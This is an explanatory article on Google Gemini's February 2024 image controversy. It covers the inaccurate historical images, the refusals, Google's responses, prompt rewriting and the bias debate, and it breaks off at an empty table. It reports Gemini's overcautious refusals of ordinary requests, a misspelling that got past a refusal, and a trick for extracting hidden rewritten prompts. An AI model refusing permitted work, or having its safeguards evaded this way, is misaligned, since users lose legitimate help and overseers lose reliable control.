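# Google Gemini's February 2024 image controversy and its effect on the debate over "woke AI"

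## What Gemini produced in February 2024 and how Google responded

Google's AI chatbot, Gemini, began making pictures on request in February 2024. Within three weeks, users had obtained images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms, a female pope and Black Founding Fathers of the United States. They had also found that Gemini often declined to draw white people. Google stopped it from making images of people on 22 February, apologised the next day, and began restoring the feature six months later.

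Critics blamed the pictures on "woke AI", a phrase for the idea that developers' safety and fairness work puts left-leaning political views into AI systems. By 24 February the phrase had appeared in the headline of a New York Times opinion column, *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (2024). The episode has since become the best-known example in that argument, and a US executive order of July 2025 cites images of this kind.

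### The launch and the first posts

Google added image generation to Gemini, then called Bard, on 1 February 2024. The pictures came from Imagen 2, a model that turns text descriptions into images. *Bard’s latest updates* offered the feature free, in English, in most countries. It promised "wide-ranging visuals" and described limits on violent, offensive and sexually explicit content, filters against images of named people, and a digital watermark, but did not mention race or sex.

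A week later, on 8 February, Bard became Gemini. Hsiao (2024), in *Bard becomes Gemini*, announced the new name along with a paid version, Gemini Advanced. (Press accounts do not all agree on the dates. Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, gives 15 February for the launch of the version that caused the trouble, but Google's own posts show that users could make images two weeks before that.)

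The complaints began on X, Elon Musk's social network, in the week of 19 February. Debarghya Das, an engineer who had worked at Google, wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist". His screenshots showed that when asked for images of a Swedish woman, an American woman and women of other countries, Gemini produced mostly or entirely women of colour. Das also cautioned that the results were probabilistic, that Google was probably running experiments and that other users might get different results, but later retellings tended to omit this.

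On 20 February another user posted Gemini's images of German soldiers. According to a New York Times report that the Bangkok Post reprinted, Gemini had refused his request for a German soldier in 1943, but when he tried again with the misspelling "Solidier", it produced several people of colour in German uniform. The Daily Dot's *Why Google’s new AI Gemini accused of refusing to acknowledge the existence* (2024) reported that by the morning of 21 February, accounts such as @EndWokeness were sharing Gemini's racially mixed pictures of popes, Vikings, nineteenth-century Scots, physicists and the Founding Fathers.

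### Two separate failures

Gemini showed people of various races and sexes in scenes where they were historically inaccurate. It also refused requests for images of white people. Much of the commentary treated these two separate failures as one.

Most of the evidence for the historical images came from screenshots, which may not show everything the user typed. The Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the Black founding father or the Nazi-era soldiers. But reporters reproduced some of the results. For *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s and received what appeared to be Black and Native American women, which Gemini introduced as "diverse" senators. The first female senator, who was white, served in 1922. A colleague of Robertson's at The Verge tried the 1943 soldier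 prompt in the mobile app and got images of a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman.

Other prompts gave less striking results. When Robertson asked for the Founding Fathers, Gemini produced almost all white men, and The Daily Dot got several white men and one man of colour. Either the output varied a good deal between attempts or Google was already changing the system that day, and these tests cannot show which. Robertson also distinguished historical prompts from general ones, which matters for judging Das's screenshots. An all-white set of German soldiers from 1943 would make historical sense, whereas "an American woman" has no single right answer, and the difficulty is representing a mixed population in a few invented portraits.

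Reports of Gemini's refusals differ. The New York Times reported that Gemini would draw Chinese and Black couples but not white ones, and that its stated reason was "to avoid perpetuating harmful stereotypes and biases". One X user who asked for "happy white people" got a gentle lecture about stereotypes, and reported that asking for "happy black people" produced a picture. The New York Sun's *‘It’s Missing the Mark Here’* described a similar difference when its reporters asked for European and African women, and for white and Black men. But when The Daily Dot asked for a white person and then for a Black person, Gemini declined both requests.

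Gemini's refusals extended beyond race. In Robertson's tests, the desktop version would not draw an American president from the 1800s. The Associated Press found on 23 February that Gemini declined to illustrate the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. The unequal treatment of white people appeared in several independent tests, though not all, and was part of a much wider pattern of refusals.

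### From "missing the mark" to the pause

Google first responded publicly on the afternoon of Wednesday 21 February, in a post on X. The company acknowledged "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions". It said the wide range of people Gemini depicted was "generally a good thing because people around the world use it", but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". The company did not identify any particular image or mention refusals in the post.

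At this stage, Google defended the feature's aim. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) quotes Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, as writing that Google designed the feature to "reflect our global user base" and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog. He added that historical contexts "have more nuance to them" and that the company would tune the system further to accommodate that.

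Google held that position for less than a day. On the morning of Thursday 22 February, it paused the generation of all images of people and promised to release an improved version "soon". Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* traced the problem to prompt rewriting, a step in which the chatbot changes the user's words before passing them to the image model. Google's statement did not discuss the mechanism.

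### Raghavan's explanation

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran Google's search engine, gave the company's fullest account on Friday 23 February. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) began by trying to limit the damage, saying that the Gemini app was separate from Google Search, the company's underlying AI models and its other products.

Raghavan wrote that Google had "tuned" the image feature, meaning it had adjusted the system's behaviour after the main training. It did this partly to avoid past problems with image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people, and partly to serve users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may want to see a range of people, he said. But someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in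 a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.

Raghavan then named two causes. The tuning meant to produce variety made no allowance for "cases that should clearly not show a range", which accounts for the soldiers and the senators. Over time the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended", so it treated harmless prompts as sensitive and refused them. Raghavan said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group or to produce inaccurate historical images. The feature would stay off until it had been through "extensive testing", and even then he could not promise that Gemini would never again produce something embarrassing or offensive.

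The Associated Press called this a "partial explanation", which seems fair. Raghavan did not publish the instructions or rules that made up the tuning, so nobody outside Google could check their wording or scope. He also did not say who had written or approved them, or what testing the feature had gone through before release. The second cause, general over-caution, would explain why Gemini refused to draw people by race, but not why, in some tests, it refused to draw white couples and drew Black and Chinese ones. It is also odd that a three-week-old feature would grow more cautious "over time", and Raghavan did not explain this.

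### The text answers

Turning off pictures of people did not affect Gemini's written answers, which critics turned to over the following weekend. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, posted a screenshot of its reply to a question about whether Elon Musk's memes or Adolf Hitler had done society more harm. According to Vibes of India's *Google Slammed After Its Gemini Chatbot Fails To Come Up With Reasonable Answer* (2024), Gemini replied that it was "not possible to say who definitively impacted society more" and that there was "no right or wrong answer". Some reports described this as equating the two men, but the chatbot had declined to rank them, which most readers still found absurd.

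The other widely shared answer concerned Caitlyn Jenner, the former Olympic athlete, who is a transgender woman. A user asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender Jenner (refer to her as a man) to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Musk was attacking the reply by Sunday 25 February. The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024), dated 5 March, quotes it as opening with "No" and then calling the question "a complex one" with "no easy answer". The version in Brussels Signal (2024) also starts with "no" and ends by leaving the decision to each individual. The BBC's technology editor, Kleinman, in *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix*, reported only that Gemini had said it would "never" be acceptable. The answer in the fuller quotations is more muddled than a fixed rule. Jenner said she would not mind being misgendered in those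 circumstances.

Musk had promoted Grok, his own AI company's chatbot, as the anti-woke alternative, but the Daily Dot (2024) found that it had given users nearly the same reply as Gemini, including the sentence "It's never acceptable to intentionally misgender someone."

When asked whether Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, Gemini answered that he had been "accused of implementing policies that some experts have characterised as fascist". A government minister accused Google of breaking Indian law, and The Week reported that the company apologised.

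By 27 February Google had evidently begun to patch individual answers. Business Insider's *Google has a new 'woke' AI problem with Gemini* (2024) retried several prompts that the technology analyst Ben Thompson had collected. Gemini no longer hedged about Hitler and Musk, and it would now help advertise beef, but it still declined to help with a campaign for fossil fuels. When Business Insider asked for comment, Google pointed to Raghavan's post, which dealt with the image feature. Tuning that feature to show a range of people cannot explain the chatbot's written answers about Hitler.

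### Pichai's memo and Brin's remark

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, addressed Gemini's "problematic text and image responses" in a memo to staff on the evening of Tuesday 27 February. He wrote that some of them had "offended our users and shown bias", called this "completely unacceptable" and said "we got it wrong". Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) published the full memo, and Google confirmed that it was genuine.

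Pichai's admission of bias was new. Google had earlier conceded inaccuracy, and Raghavan had conceded that the model overcompensated and was too cautious. Pichai did not specify in the memo what the bias was or whom it disfavoured. Hetzner wrote in Fortune that Pichai had conceded "favoritism toward ethnic minorities and people of color", but those words are Hetzner's paraphrase.

Pichai promised five kinds of change:

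- structural changes
- updated product guidelines
- improved launch processes
- "robust evals and red-teaming", meaning systematic tests of the system's answers and deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- technical recommendations

He gave no dates or names for any of them. He wrote that teams were working around the clock and already saw "substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts".

Google co-founder Sergey Brin was blunter about how the feature came to be released. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*, reported on 4 March that Brin had told an audience in San Francisco, "We definitely messed up on the image generation". He thought it was "mostly due to not thorough testing". No one else at the top of Google came closer to explaining what Raghavan had left out, but Brin's was an offhand remark, not the finding of an inquiry.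 Hsiao had written on 8 February of "extensive trust and safety checks", but those concerned Gemini Advanced, the paid chatbot, and she did not mention any checks on the image feature.

Brin also said that Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases" and that this was not intentional. He said that any text model, including ChatGPT and Grok, would produce statements that felt far left if tested deeply enough. He added that Gemini should already be at least 80 per cent better on the test cases Google had covered.

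### The return of images of people

On 26 February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI research division, DeepMind, said he hoped to restore Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people within the "next couple of weeks", according to the Daily Maverick (2024). Google did not announce the feature's return until 28 August 2024, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024).

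In *New in Gemini*, Google announced that it was moving the chatbot to a new image model, Imagen 3, and that images of people would follow "over the coming days". Subscribers to the paid Advanced, Business and Enterprise plans got them first, in an English early-access version. Google ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. It listed its changes as technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and "clear product principles", which correspond to three of the five items in Pichai's memo. It did not say what had become of the other two, structural changes and new launch processes, and it did not mention February. Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again with the upgraded Imagen 3* said that the new model had guardrails against overcorrecting for diversity,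 but Google's announcement mentions only "built-in safeguards".

Google published a set of principles for the chatbot in *Our approach to the Gemini app*. The document is undated, but it describes Gems, a feature released on 28 August, as still to come, so it dates from the months before the return. Google wrote that Gemini should follow the user's directions, should not convey "a particular opinion or set of beliefs" unless told to, and should not judge the user's point of view. One passage reads like a belated reply to the Jenner question. It uses the example "should you insult someone to prevent a murder?" and explains that such scenarios are so unlikely that serious answers to them rarely if ever appear in a model's training data.

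Free users waited longer than paying users to generate images of people. Li reports in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* that the feature reached some free accounts about a week after Google opened document uploads to everyone. Google's *Release updates* (2025) dates the upload change to 20 February 2025, so free users began getting the feature roughly a year after the pause.

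## How a request for a picture was changed before it was drawn

Raghavan did not explain how Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. The best-supported account is prompt rewriting, in which a request took this route:

1. The user typed a prompt, such as "a person walking a dog".
2. Gemini, a large language model, either refused the request or went on with it.
3. If it went on, Gemini wrote a new prompt, usually longer than the original.
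4. Imagen 2, a separate system, turned the new prompt into pictures.
5. Gemini showed the pictures to the user, without the text that had produced them.

*Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (Tom's Guide, 2024) took its title from the third step, in which the chatbot acts as an intermediary between the user and the image generator.

Most prompt rewriting has nothing to do with race. A short prompt leaves nearly everything about a picture open, and image models do better with detail. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) reports that when asked for a banana, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 first expanded the request into a paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. Google still rewrites prompts for its later image models. Google Cloud's developer page *Use prompt rewriter* lists the feature as on by default for versions of Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 and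 describes it as a way to get better pictures. Developers can switch it off, and they can read the rewritten text if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words.

### What Google admitted and what outsiders worked out

Google publicly acknowledged what it had been trying to do and that it had failed, but it did not explain the mechanism. In Barcelona on 26 February, Hassabis said Google had wanted Gemini to show a "universal range of possibilities". Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back 'in a few weeks'* (2024) quotes him as calling this a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly".

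Hassabis had also discussed the matter on the podcast Hard Fork, in an episode recorded on the Wednesday, a day before the pause, according to the podcast's description (2024). Platformer advertised the interview as covering "why Gemini rewrites your prompts to show you more diversity". That wording is the interviewers', so it doesn't amount to confirmation from Hassabis. A listener's summary, *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, reduces his answer to the generic point that Gemini should do what the user wants.

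Users reported seeing the rewritten prompts. McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* says that Peter Gostev posted a trick on LinkedIn about two weeks before the pause that made Gemini reveal the text it used to generate images. Gostev saw that Gemini explicitly added ethnicities to users' prompts, and thought this overcompensated for bias in the training data. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) gave "South Asian" and "non-binary" as examples of terms that Gemini seemed to insert, and mentioned an X user who claimed to have got Gemini to describe the system. Chatbots sometimes invent such descriptions, so one alone would be weak evidence, but Gostev posted his before the public row began, and the later account is consistent with it.

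The rest is inference from similar products. In The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, suggested two possible mechanisms. Google might have been adding terms to prompts, perhaps at random, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or Gemini might have generated, say, ten pictures, ranked them by skin tone and displayed the four with the darkest-skinned people.

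Ranking works only if the image model has already drawn some darker-skinned people for that prompt. The reporter for Tom's Guide asked ImageFX, another Google tool that uses Imagen 2, for pictures of people from medieval England and got historically accurate results, so a ranking system would have had few darker-skinned people to choose from. This was one informal test, but together with Gostev's report it makes words added to the prompt the more likely explanation.

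It is not known how often Gemini added words to a request, but the changes did not remove white people from every set of images. Shortly before the pause, a Washington Post reporter tried six prompts that did not mention race, including requests for an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and Gemini produced images of white people.

### The problem the rule was meant to solve

Image models learn from captioned pictures, mostly from the web. They are trained to reproduce the patterns in that material, including its biases, as OpenAI explained in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. If most captioned pictures of lawyers show white men, a request for "a lawyer" will usually produce a white man.

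Image models can exaggerate real disparities. The Washington Post had tested Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image model, by asking for a person receiving social services. The model drew only non-white people, most of them darker-skinned. In US Census Bureau survey data, 63 per cent of food-stamp recipients were white and 27 per cent were Black.

Newer models have the same kind of bias. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) ran four prompts that specify nothing about a person, such as "someone, photorealistic", 400 times each on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. More than 96 per cent of the 3,200 pictures showed people classed as white. Google's model produced more women than men, and OpenAI's produced more men than women. Balestri used both models through developer interfaces, so the results are not evidence of what instructions the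 Gemini app may add.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures with US census data instead of an even split between races. Mucher and colleagues gave three models 150 prompts, each naming an occupation, a place or a surname, and generated 100 pictures per prompt. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than the two rival models did, which is the opposite of the error that made Gemini notorious. The test was limited because it used cheap, fast versions of the models and relied on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the faces by race.

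Mitchell would rather developers fixed the training data than patched the output. That is expensive because the data sets contain billions of captioned pictures, and it can create or amplify demographic biases, as OpenAI found when it filtered unwanted material out of DALL·E 2's training data. Adding a rule to the chatbot costs far less. Platformer pointed out that such a rule also gives a chatbot that knows nothing about the user a better chance of offering at least one suitable picture. According to McKay, Adobe instead used the location in a user's profile to choose which ethnicities to show, unless the prompt named one.

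### OpenAI's two precedents

OpenAI had added a diversity rule to a public product in July 2022. In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, it announced a technique for prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, "like 'firefighter'". After the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

That "12x" figure comes from OpenAI's internal evaluation and measures what users noticed, not whether the people in the pictures suited the prompt. OpenAI did not give the percentages behind it, so the rise could have been from 1 per cent to 12 or from 8 to 96. OpenAI did not describe the technique in the announcement, but Ars Technica reports that it inserted words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" where the user could not see them, and that some early results were awkward.

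The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI's document on the model's risks and safeguards, explains that by October 2023 the company had moved the job of changing users' requests to ChatGPT, which rewrote each request and sent the result to DALL·E 3. In an early trial, the people in the pictures tended to be "primarily white, young, and female". OpenAI therefore tuned the rewriting to specify more varied people when a prompt left this open. It illustrated the change with pictures made from the prompt "A portrait of a veterinarian" before and after the tuning.

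OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting may change a prompt's meaning and that early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none. It also tested whether ChatGPT modified the right prompts in the right way. Wording the system prompt more carefully raised the score on these tests from 60.8 to 64.0, and having a second language model revise the prompt raised it to as much as 77.1. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience. It therefore knew, four months before the Gemini controversy, that a second revision of the prompt worked better but had drawbacks.

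The rule OpenAI released worked inconsistently. In March and April 2024, Baum and Villasenor asked DALL·E 3 for "a group of rich people", and the rewritten prompt began "A diverse group". When they asked for "rich people", the rewritten prompt did not mention diversity. They then generated 20 pictures of "a successful person", and every one appeared to show a young white man. None of the 20 rewritten prompts specified race, sex or age, so those traits came from the image model.

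Image models also respond differently to the same kind of instruction. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, found that diversity prompts changed Imagen 4's pictures strongly and DALL·E 3's only a little. Grok-2 Image, from Musk's company, often overcorrected, producing pictures that were uniform in the other direction.

### One rule, two prompts

Suppose a chatbot adds a random race and sex to any prompt that asks for a person without specifying either. Given "a person walking a dog", it might send the image model "a South Asian woman walking a dog". That picture is fine, because the user left the person's race and sex open, and people of every race and sex walk dogs.

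The request "a 1943 German soldier" doesn't mention race or sex either, so the same rule applies. The chatbot sends "a South Asian woman as a 1943 German soldier" to the image model, which draws what the words describe. The user had greatly narrowed the possibilities by giving a date and an army, but the rule depends only on whether the request mentions race or sex.

Such a rule can produce errors quickly, as a hypothetical example shows (Google's actual setting is unknown). Suppose the chatbot makes four pictures, each showing one person, and assigns each person one of four racial groups, including white, with equal probability. On average, all four people will be white in one set out of 256 (¼ × ¼ × ¼ × ¼), and none will be white in 81 sets out of 256, nearly a third. Both outcomes are harmless if the prompt asks for dog-walkers. If all four people should be white, 255 sets out of 256 will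 contain at least one mistake, and users who look for mistakes will find them at once.

The rule therefore has to take context into account before it adds anything. Ars Technica suggested an instruction not to insert diversity when the prompt concerns a historical subject. That would work for the soldier prompt but would be too crude for some others. A request for "a pope" need not mean a past pope, and The Washington Post noted that several cardinals then considered contenders for the office were Black men from African countries. The Catholic Church does bar women from the office, so the female pope and the Black pope, which many critics mocked together, are different kinds of error, and the Black pope may not be an error at all.

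A context test would not have fixed the refusals, which arose at an earlier step. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* quotes Gemini's reply to a request for a picture of a white person, which described the user as "implicitly asking for an image that embodies a stereotyped view of whiteness". When asked for a picture of a Black person, Gemini again declined, but it offered and then supplied images celebrating Black people's achievements. A rule that adds words to a prompt does not produce replies like these. OpenAI lists refusals and prompt rewriting as separate safeguards in DALL·E 3, and Raghavan gave over-caution as a separate cause. Platformer conflated the two by attributing the refusals to prompt rewriting.

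### Measuring the cost in accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, tested how diversity instructions affect pictures of historical events. They assembled 756 cases, 600 on race and 156 on gender, each pairing an event with a group who took part in it. A language model used Wikipedia passages to label who had been there. Two people checked a sample of 130 and found about 93 per cent of the labels correct. Wan and colleagues then asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of each group, with and without a diversity instruction, and used software to classify the faces. They could not test Gemini because Google had paused it.

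They reported that the instructions increased "divergence" from the true level of diversity by 181.66 per cent and cut accuracy by 11.03 per cent. Both are relative changes, and the first is easy to misread. Wan and colleagues counted the racial groups in a picture as a share of seven possible groups, and the sexes as a share of two, then subtracted the true share. Without an instruction, DALL·E 3 overshot by 18.98 percentage points on race and 5.22 on gender. With one, it overshot by about 29.7 and 21.2. Those are rises of 57 and 307 per cent, and 181.66 is their average. The gender figure dominates because it started so low. On race, the pictures went from about 1.3 groups too many to about 2.1. (One row of gender scores is identical for the two models, which looks like a copying slip, but the other instruction tested gave nearly the same result.)

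Accuracy here means the share of possible groups that a picture correctly included or correctly left out. When asked for diversity, DALL·E 3 fell from 64.9 to about 56.5 per cent accuracy on race and from 78.4 to about 70.7 per cent on gender, a relative fall of about 11 per cent on average. It got more than a third of the racial categories wrong even without that instruction, so removing it would not have made the model's historical pictures reliable.

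Looking up facts first was more dependable than only telling the language model to think step by step. Wan and colleagues had the model add facts from relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt, alongside the diversity instruction. Accuracy on which racial groups appeared rose by over 22 per cent relative to the instruction alone, to about 69 per cent, which was also higher than with no instruction. With only the step-by-step prompt, the model's output sometimes correctly stated that only men had taken part in an event but then included a plan to change that.

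Users notice whether there is a reason for the variety in the images they get. In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 29 people, recruited through university departments and student groups, build collages with four image tools. One tool imitated Gemini by rewriting prompts for diversity, using an instruction reportedly leaked from DALL·E. Another searched Wikipedia for disputed interpretations of the prompt and let the user choose one. They called this tool "agonistic", after a school of political thought that treats conflict as a normal part of democracy.

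Participants felt less in control with the rewriting tool than with a plain image generator, and rejected many of its pictures as inaccurate. One said its images of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked as if "modern people were slapped into the wrong time period". Participants gave diversity as a reason for 28 per cent of the images they added with the rewriting tool, against 48 per cent with the agonistic one. A participant who asked for the signing of the Declaration of Independence got non-white signatories from the agonistic tool too, but with a source showing that Haiti also had a declaration of independence, and concluded that the original idea had been too narrow. The study was small and the researchers were testing their own design, but the complaints about the rewriting tool closely match those about Gemini.

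Shaw and colleagues avoided DALL·E because its developer interface rewrites prompts behind the scenes. OpenAI may also have rewritten the prompts for the DALL·E 3 pictures that Factuality Tax describes as made without an instruction, which raises doubts about that paper's results.

The chatbot's part of the task is to judge when a difference between groups matters. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that treating every group alike is sometimes wrong. The US military draft, for example, applies to men and not to women. They separate questions of fact, such as who can be drafted, from questions of value, such as whether an insult does more harm to one group than to another. They tested ten language models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods of reducing bias may make models worse at judging when differences matter. The test used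 text rather than pictures, but it is relevant to Gemini because a language model rewrote the image requests. The race of German soldiers in 1943 is a question of fact, but how varied a set of imaginary chief executives should look depends on values.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation for such failures. Models may be able to recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment when they must spot a difference and decide what follows from it at once. Splitting the task in two improved results across four benchmarks and ten models. For an image request, that would mean first checking whether the prompt leaves a person's race or sex open, and then choosing words to add.

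## Whether the images proved political bias

A rule that added words about race to prompts regardless of context would explain the images of soldiers and senators, but not why Google released such a rule. Different commentators blamed left-wing ideology inside the company, rushed engineering, too little work on ethics, and developers' inability to predict the effects of their instructions. These explanations overlap, and some people held more than one.

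### Ideology at Google

Elon Musk blamed Jack Krawczyk, the product lead, calling him "a big part of why Google's AI is so racist and sexist", according to Hetzner. Critics had accused Krawczyk of a history of politically charged views, and he had made his X account private the day before. The New York Post put the story on its cover with the words "History messin'", Platformer reported.

Ben Thompson made a fuller argument in his technology business newsletter, Stratechery. On 21 February, when the complaints concerned only pictures, he thought the most generous interpretation was that Google feared criticism. Gemini's written answers changed his mind. He reasoned that a timid company would not let its chatbot hesitate over whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality (rules that make internet providers treat all traffic equally) had done more harm. He thought the answers shared "a consistent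 viewpoint", which Nate Silver had called "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors".

Thompson blamed Google's company culture. He drew on the management scholar Edgar Schein's idea that a successful company's assumptions harden until its staff can no longer question them. Microsoft's employees, protected by the dominance of Windows, had once paraded a mock hearse for the iPhone. Thompson argued that Google's dominance in search had similarly let people there believe they had a right, even an obligation, to tell users what to think. He cited a leaked video of a staff meeting at which executives expressed dismay at the 2016 election result. Google said at the time that nobody at the meeting had suggested that political bias influenced its products. Thompson wanted Google to remove employees who used the company to pursue a political programme, along with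 the managers who had let them, up to and including Pichai.

This argument requires only that nobody with the power to stop the release found the pictures odd, or felt free to say so, not that anyone gave a secret order to falsify history. *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) offers some support. In it, several former employees say that Google put the ideology of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of excellence, and one describes policing their own language at work every day. Silver added that drawing groups such as Vikings or ice hockey players was "the base case, not an edge case", so any reasonable testing should have caught the problem.

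Gemini's refusals are the other main support for this view. Noahpinion's *This is not a good way to fight racism in America* pointed out that it refused to draw white people on the grounds that the pictures would perpetuate stereotypes, yet readily drew stereotyped Native Americans and Asians.

A diversity instruction is not in itself proof of ideology, because Google had a real problem to solve. Researchers had repeatedly measured the bias it set out to correct. One study found that OpenAI's DALL·E 2 drew white men 97 per cent of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director". Pirate Wires' *Google's AI Is an Anti-White Lunatic* went too far when it called this bias "hypothetical" and "as-of-yet undiscovered".

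### A rushed repair

Reed Albergotti, who broke the news of Pichai's memo for Semafor, wrote in the same article that the controversy "isn't really about bias". He argued that Google had tried to reduce bias but made technical errors in the guardrails on top of its underlying models, and that competition in AI had forced the company, which had grown slow, to speed up. He thought nobody at Google had set out to make the pope a woman or to equate Musk with Hitler. Pichai's memo conceded that the answers had "shown bias", but the two statements are compatible if Albergotti meant motives and Pichai meant results.

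Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, gave Platformer a similar account. He said the intervention "wasn't exactly elegant". A better one would have to depict both history and the present accurately, including the fact that not all chief executives today are white men. Willner thought this could be done with a lot of work, but suspected that Google had not given its staff the resources to do it properly in the time available. He was guessing about a competitor, but his guess is consistent with Brin's later remark about poor testing and with Google's schedule. Within about a week, the company renamed its chatbot, launched a paid version and announced its next model, Gemini 1.5.

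Haste can explain why mistakes got through, even though they all ran in one direction. If a rule corrects pictures by adding non-white people, its typical error will be to add too many. The unequal refusals are harder to explain this way because they did not come from that rule.

### Too little ethics work

Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired as co-lead of its Ethical AI team, argued in TIME that the critics had it backwards and that Google had failed to apply the lessons of AI ethics. Before a release, she argued, developers should work out how people will use and misuse the system, and what a good result would be in each case. For Gemini, that meant distinguishing requests for historical scenes from requests for varied groups of people, and recognizing ambiguous or malicious requests. Google seemed instead to have chosen a "one size fits all" approach.

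Mitchell credited the developers with foreseeing that the model might over-represent white people in neutral or positive pictures. She suspected that they had noticed this risk because a pro-white bias was an obvious public-relations danger, whereas the need to judge context was less obvious. She wrote that the people best at anticipating uses that require this judgment usually have less power than engineers, and she guessed that this had been true of Gemini.

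Nobody outside Google can check that guess, and Mitchell had an old dispute with the company. There is also a danger of defining ethics work so that it can never be at fault, since whoever wrote the diversity instruction presumably thought they were doing ethics work too. Still, her diagnosis can be tested by checking whether more attention to context improves the pictures, as it did in the Factuality Tax experiments.

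In *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, Phan focuses more on the tools, arguing that companies often have only "brittle" fixes, such as adding words to prompts. Phan attributes the belief in a woke conspiracy to "paranoid whiteness", a search for evidence of victimhood even in pictures that everyone knows are fake. This may help explain why the images spread, but it is a claim about the critics' motives and does not answer their point about the refusals, which reporters reproduced.

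Gilliard (2024) began *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis* by asking whether there is a right way for Google's AI to create fake images of Nazis. Google assumed in its apology that there was.

### A failure of control

Some people who worry about more powerful AI systems were less concerned about the images' political slant than about Google's failure to anticipate them. Despite its reputation for caution, Google had released a leading model that failed on simple requests, without anyone having to trick it.

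On this view, the politics of the staff hardly matter. Either they did not intend the model to produce images of Black Nazis and failed to foresee the effects of their instruction, or they did intend it and Google had no reliable way of catching employees whose aims differed from its own. Either failure could be catastrophic in a system capable of serious damage. In this case, Google suffered some embarrassment and could switch the feature off.

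Gemini's images are not an especially good example of unpredictable AI, because OpenAI had already warned publicly of the risk and Google could have found the fault in an afternoon by trying some historical prompts. Brin's admission that Google did not know why its text model leaned left is better evidence of unpredictability, because he was describing behaviour the developer could not explain even after looking for a cause.

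### What Google intended

Google wanted varied pictures, and Krawczyk and Raghavan both said so. The company denies wanting false history or refusals to draw any particular group.

The denial about history is easy to believe. Platformer inferred from the wording of Google's first post that even the refusals were "a bug rather than a policy choice". Gemini also still produced images of white people when The Washington Post tried prompts that did not mention race, which would be strange if someone had set out to remove them.

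The refusals are harder to interpret because of the reasons Gemini gave. When Fox News Digital asked for images celebrating white people's achievements, Gemini replied that media representation had "overwhelmingly favored White individuals" and that focusing on them risked perpetuating the imbalance. That is a political argument about one group, which general nervousness about race would not produce. But a chatbot generates its explanations the same way it generates other text, so the reply does not show that anyone at Google had written such a rule. Gemini could have picked up the argument from its training data, from the people who rated its answers during tuning, or from a written policy, and only a written policy would be a deliberate decision to treat white people differently.

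Google's internal records, such as test results, rater guidelines and any employee objections, could settle much of the argument, but outsiders cannot see them. If testers had reported the Nazi-era pictures and managers had released the feature anyway, Thompson's case would be much stronger. If nobody had tried a historical prompt, Albergotti and Willner would look right. Krawczyk's old posts show his political views, but not what he told his engineers to build.

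### Google or the whole industry

Meta's image generator, Imagine, made similar historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that Google's own culture was not the whole explanation.

The refusals were not unique to Google either. For Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence*, Fox News Digital gave four chatbots five requests in February 2024, repeating each one for white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people.

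| Request | Gemini | Meta AI | Microsoft Copilot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
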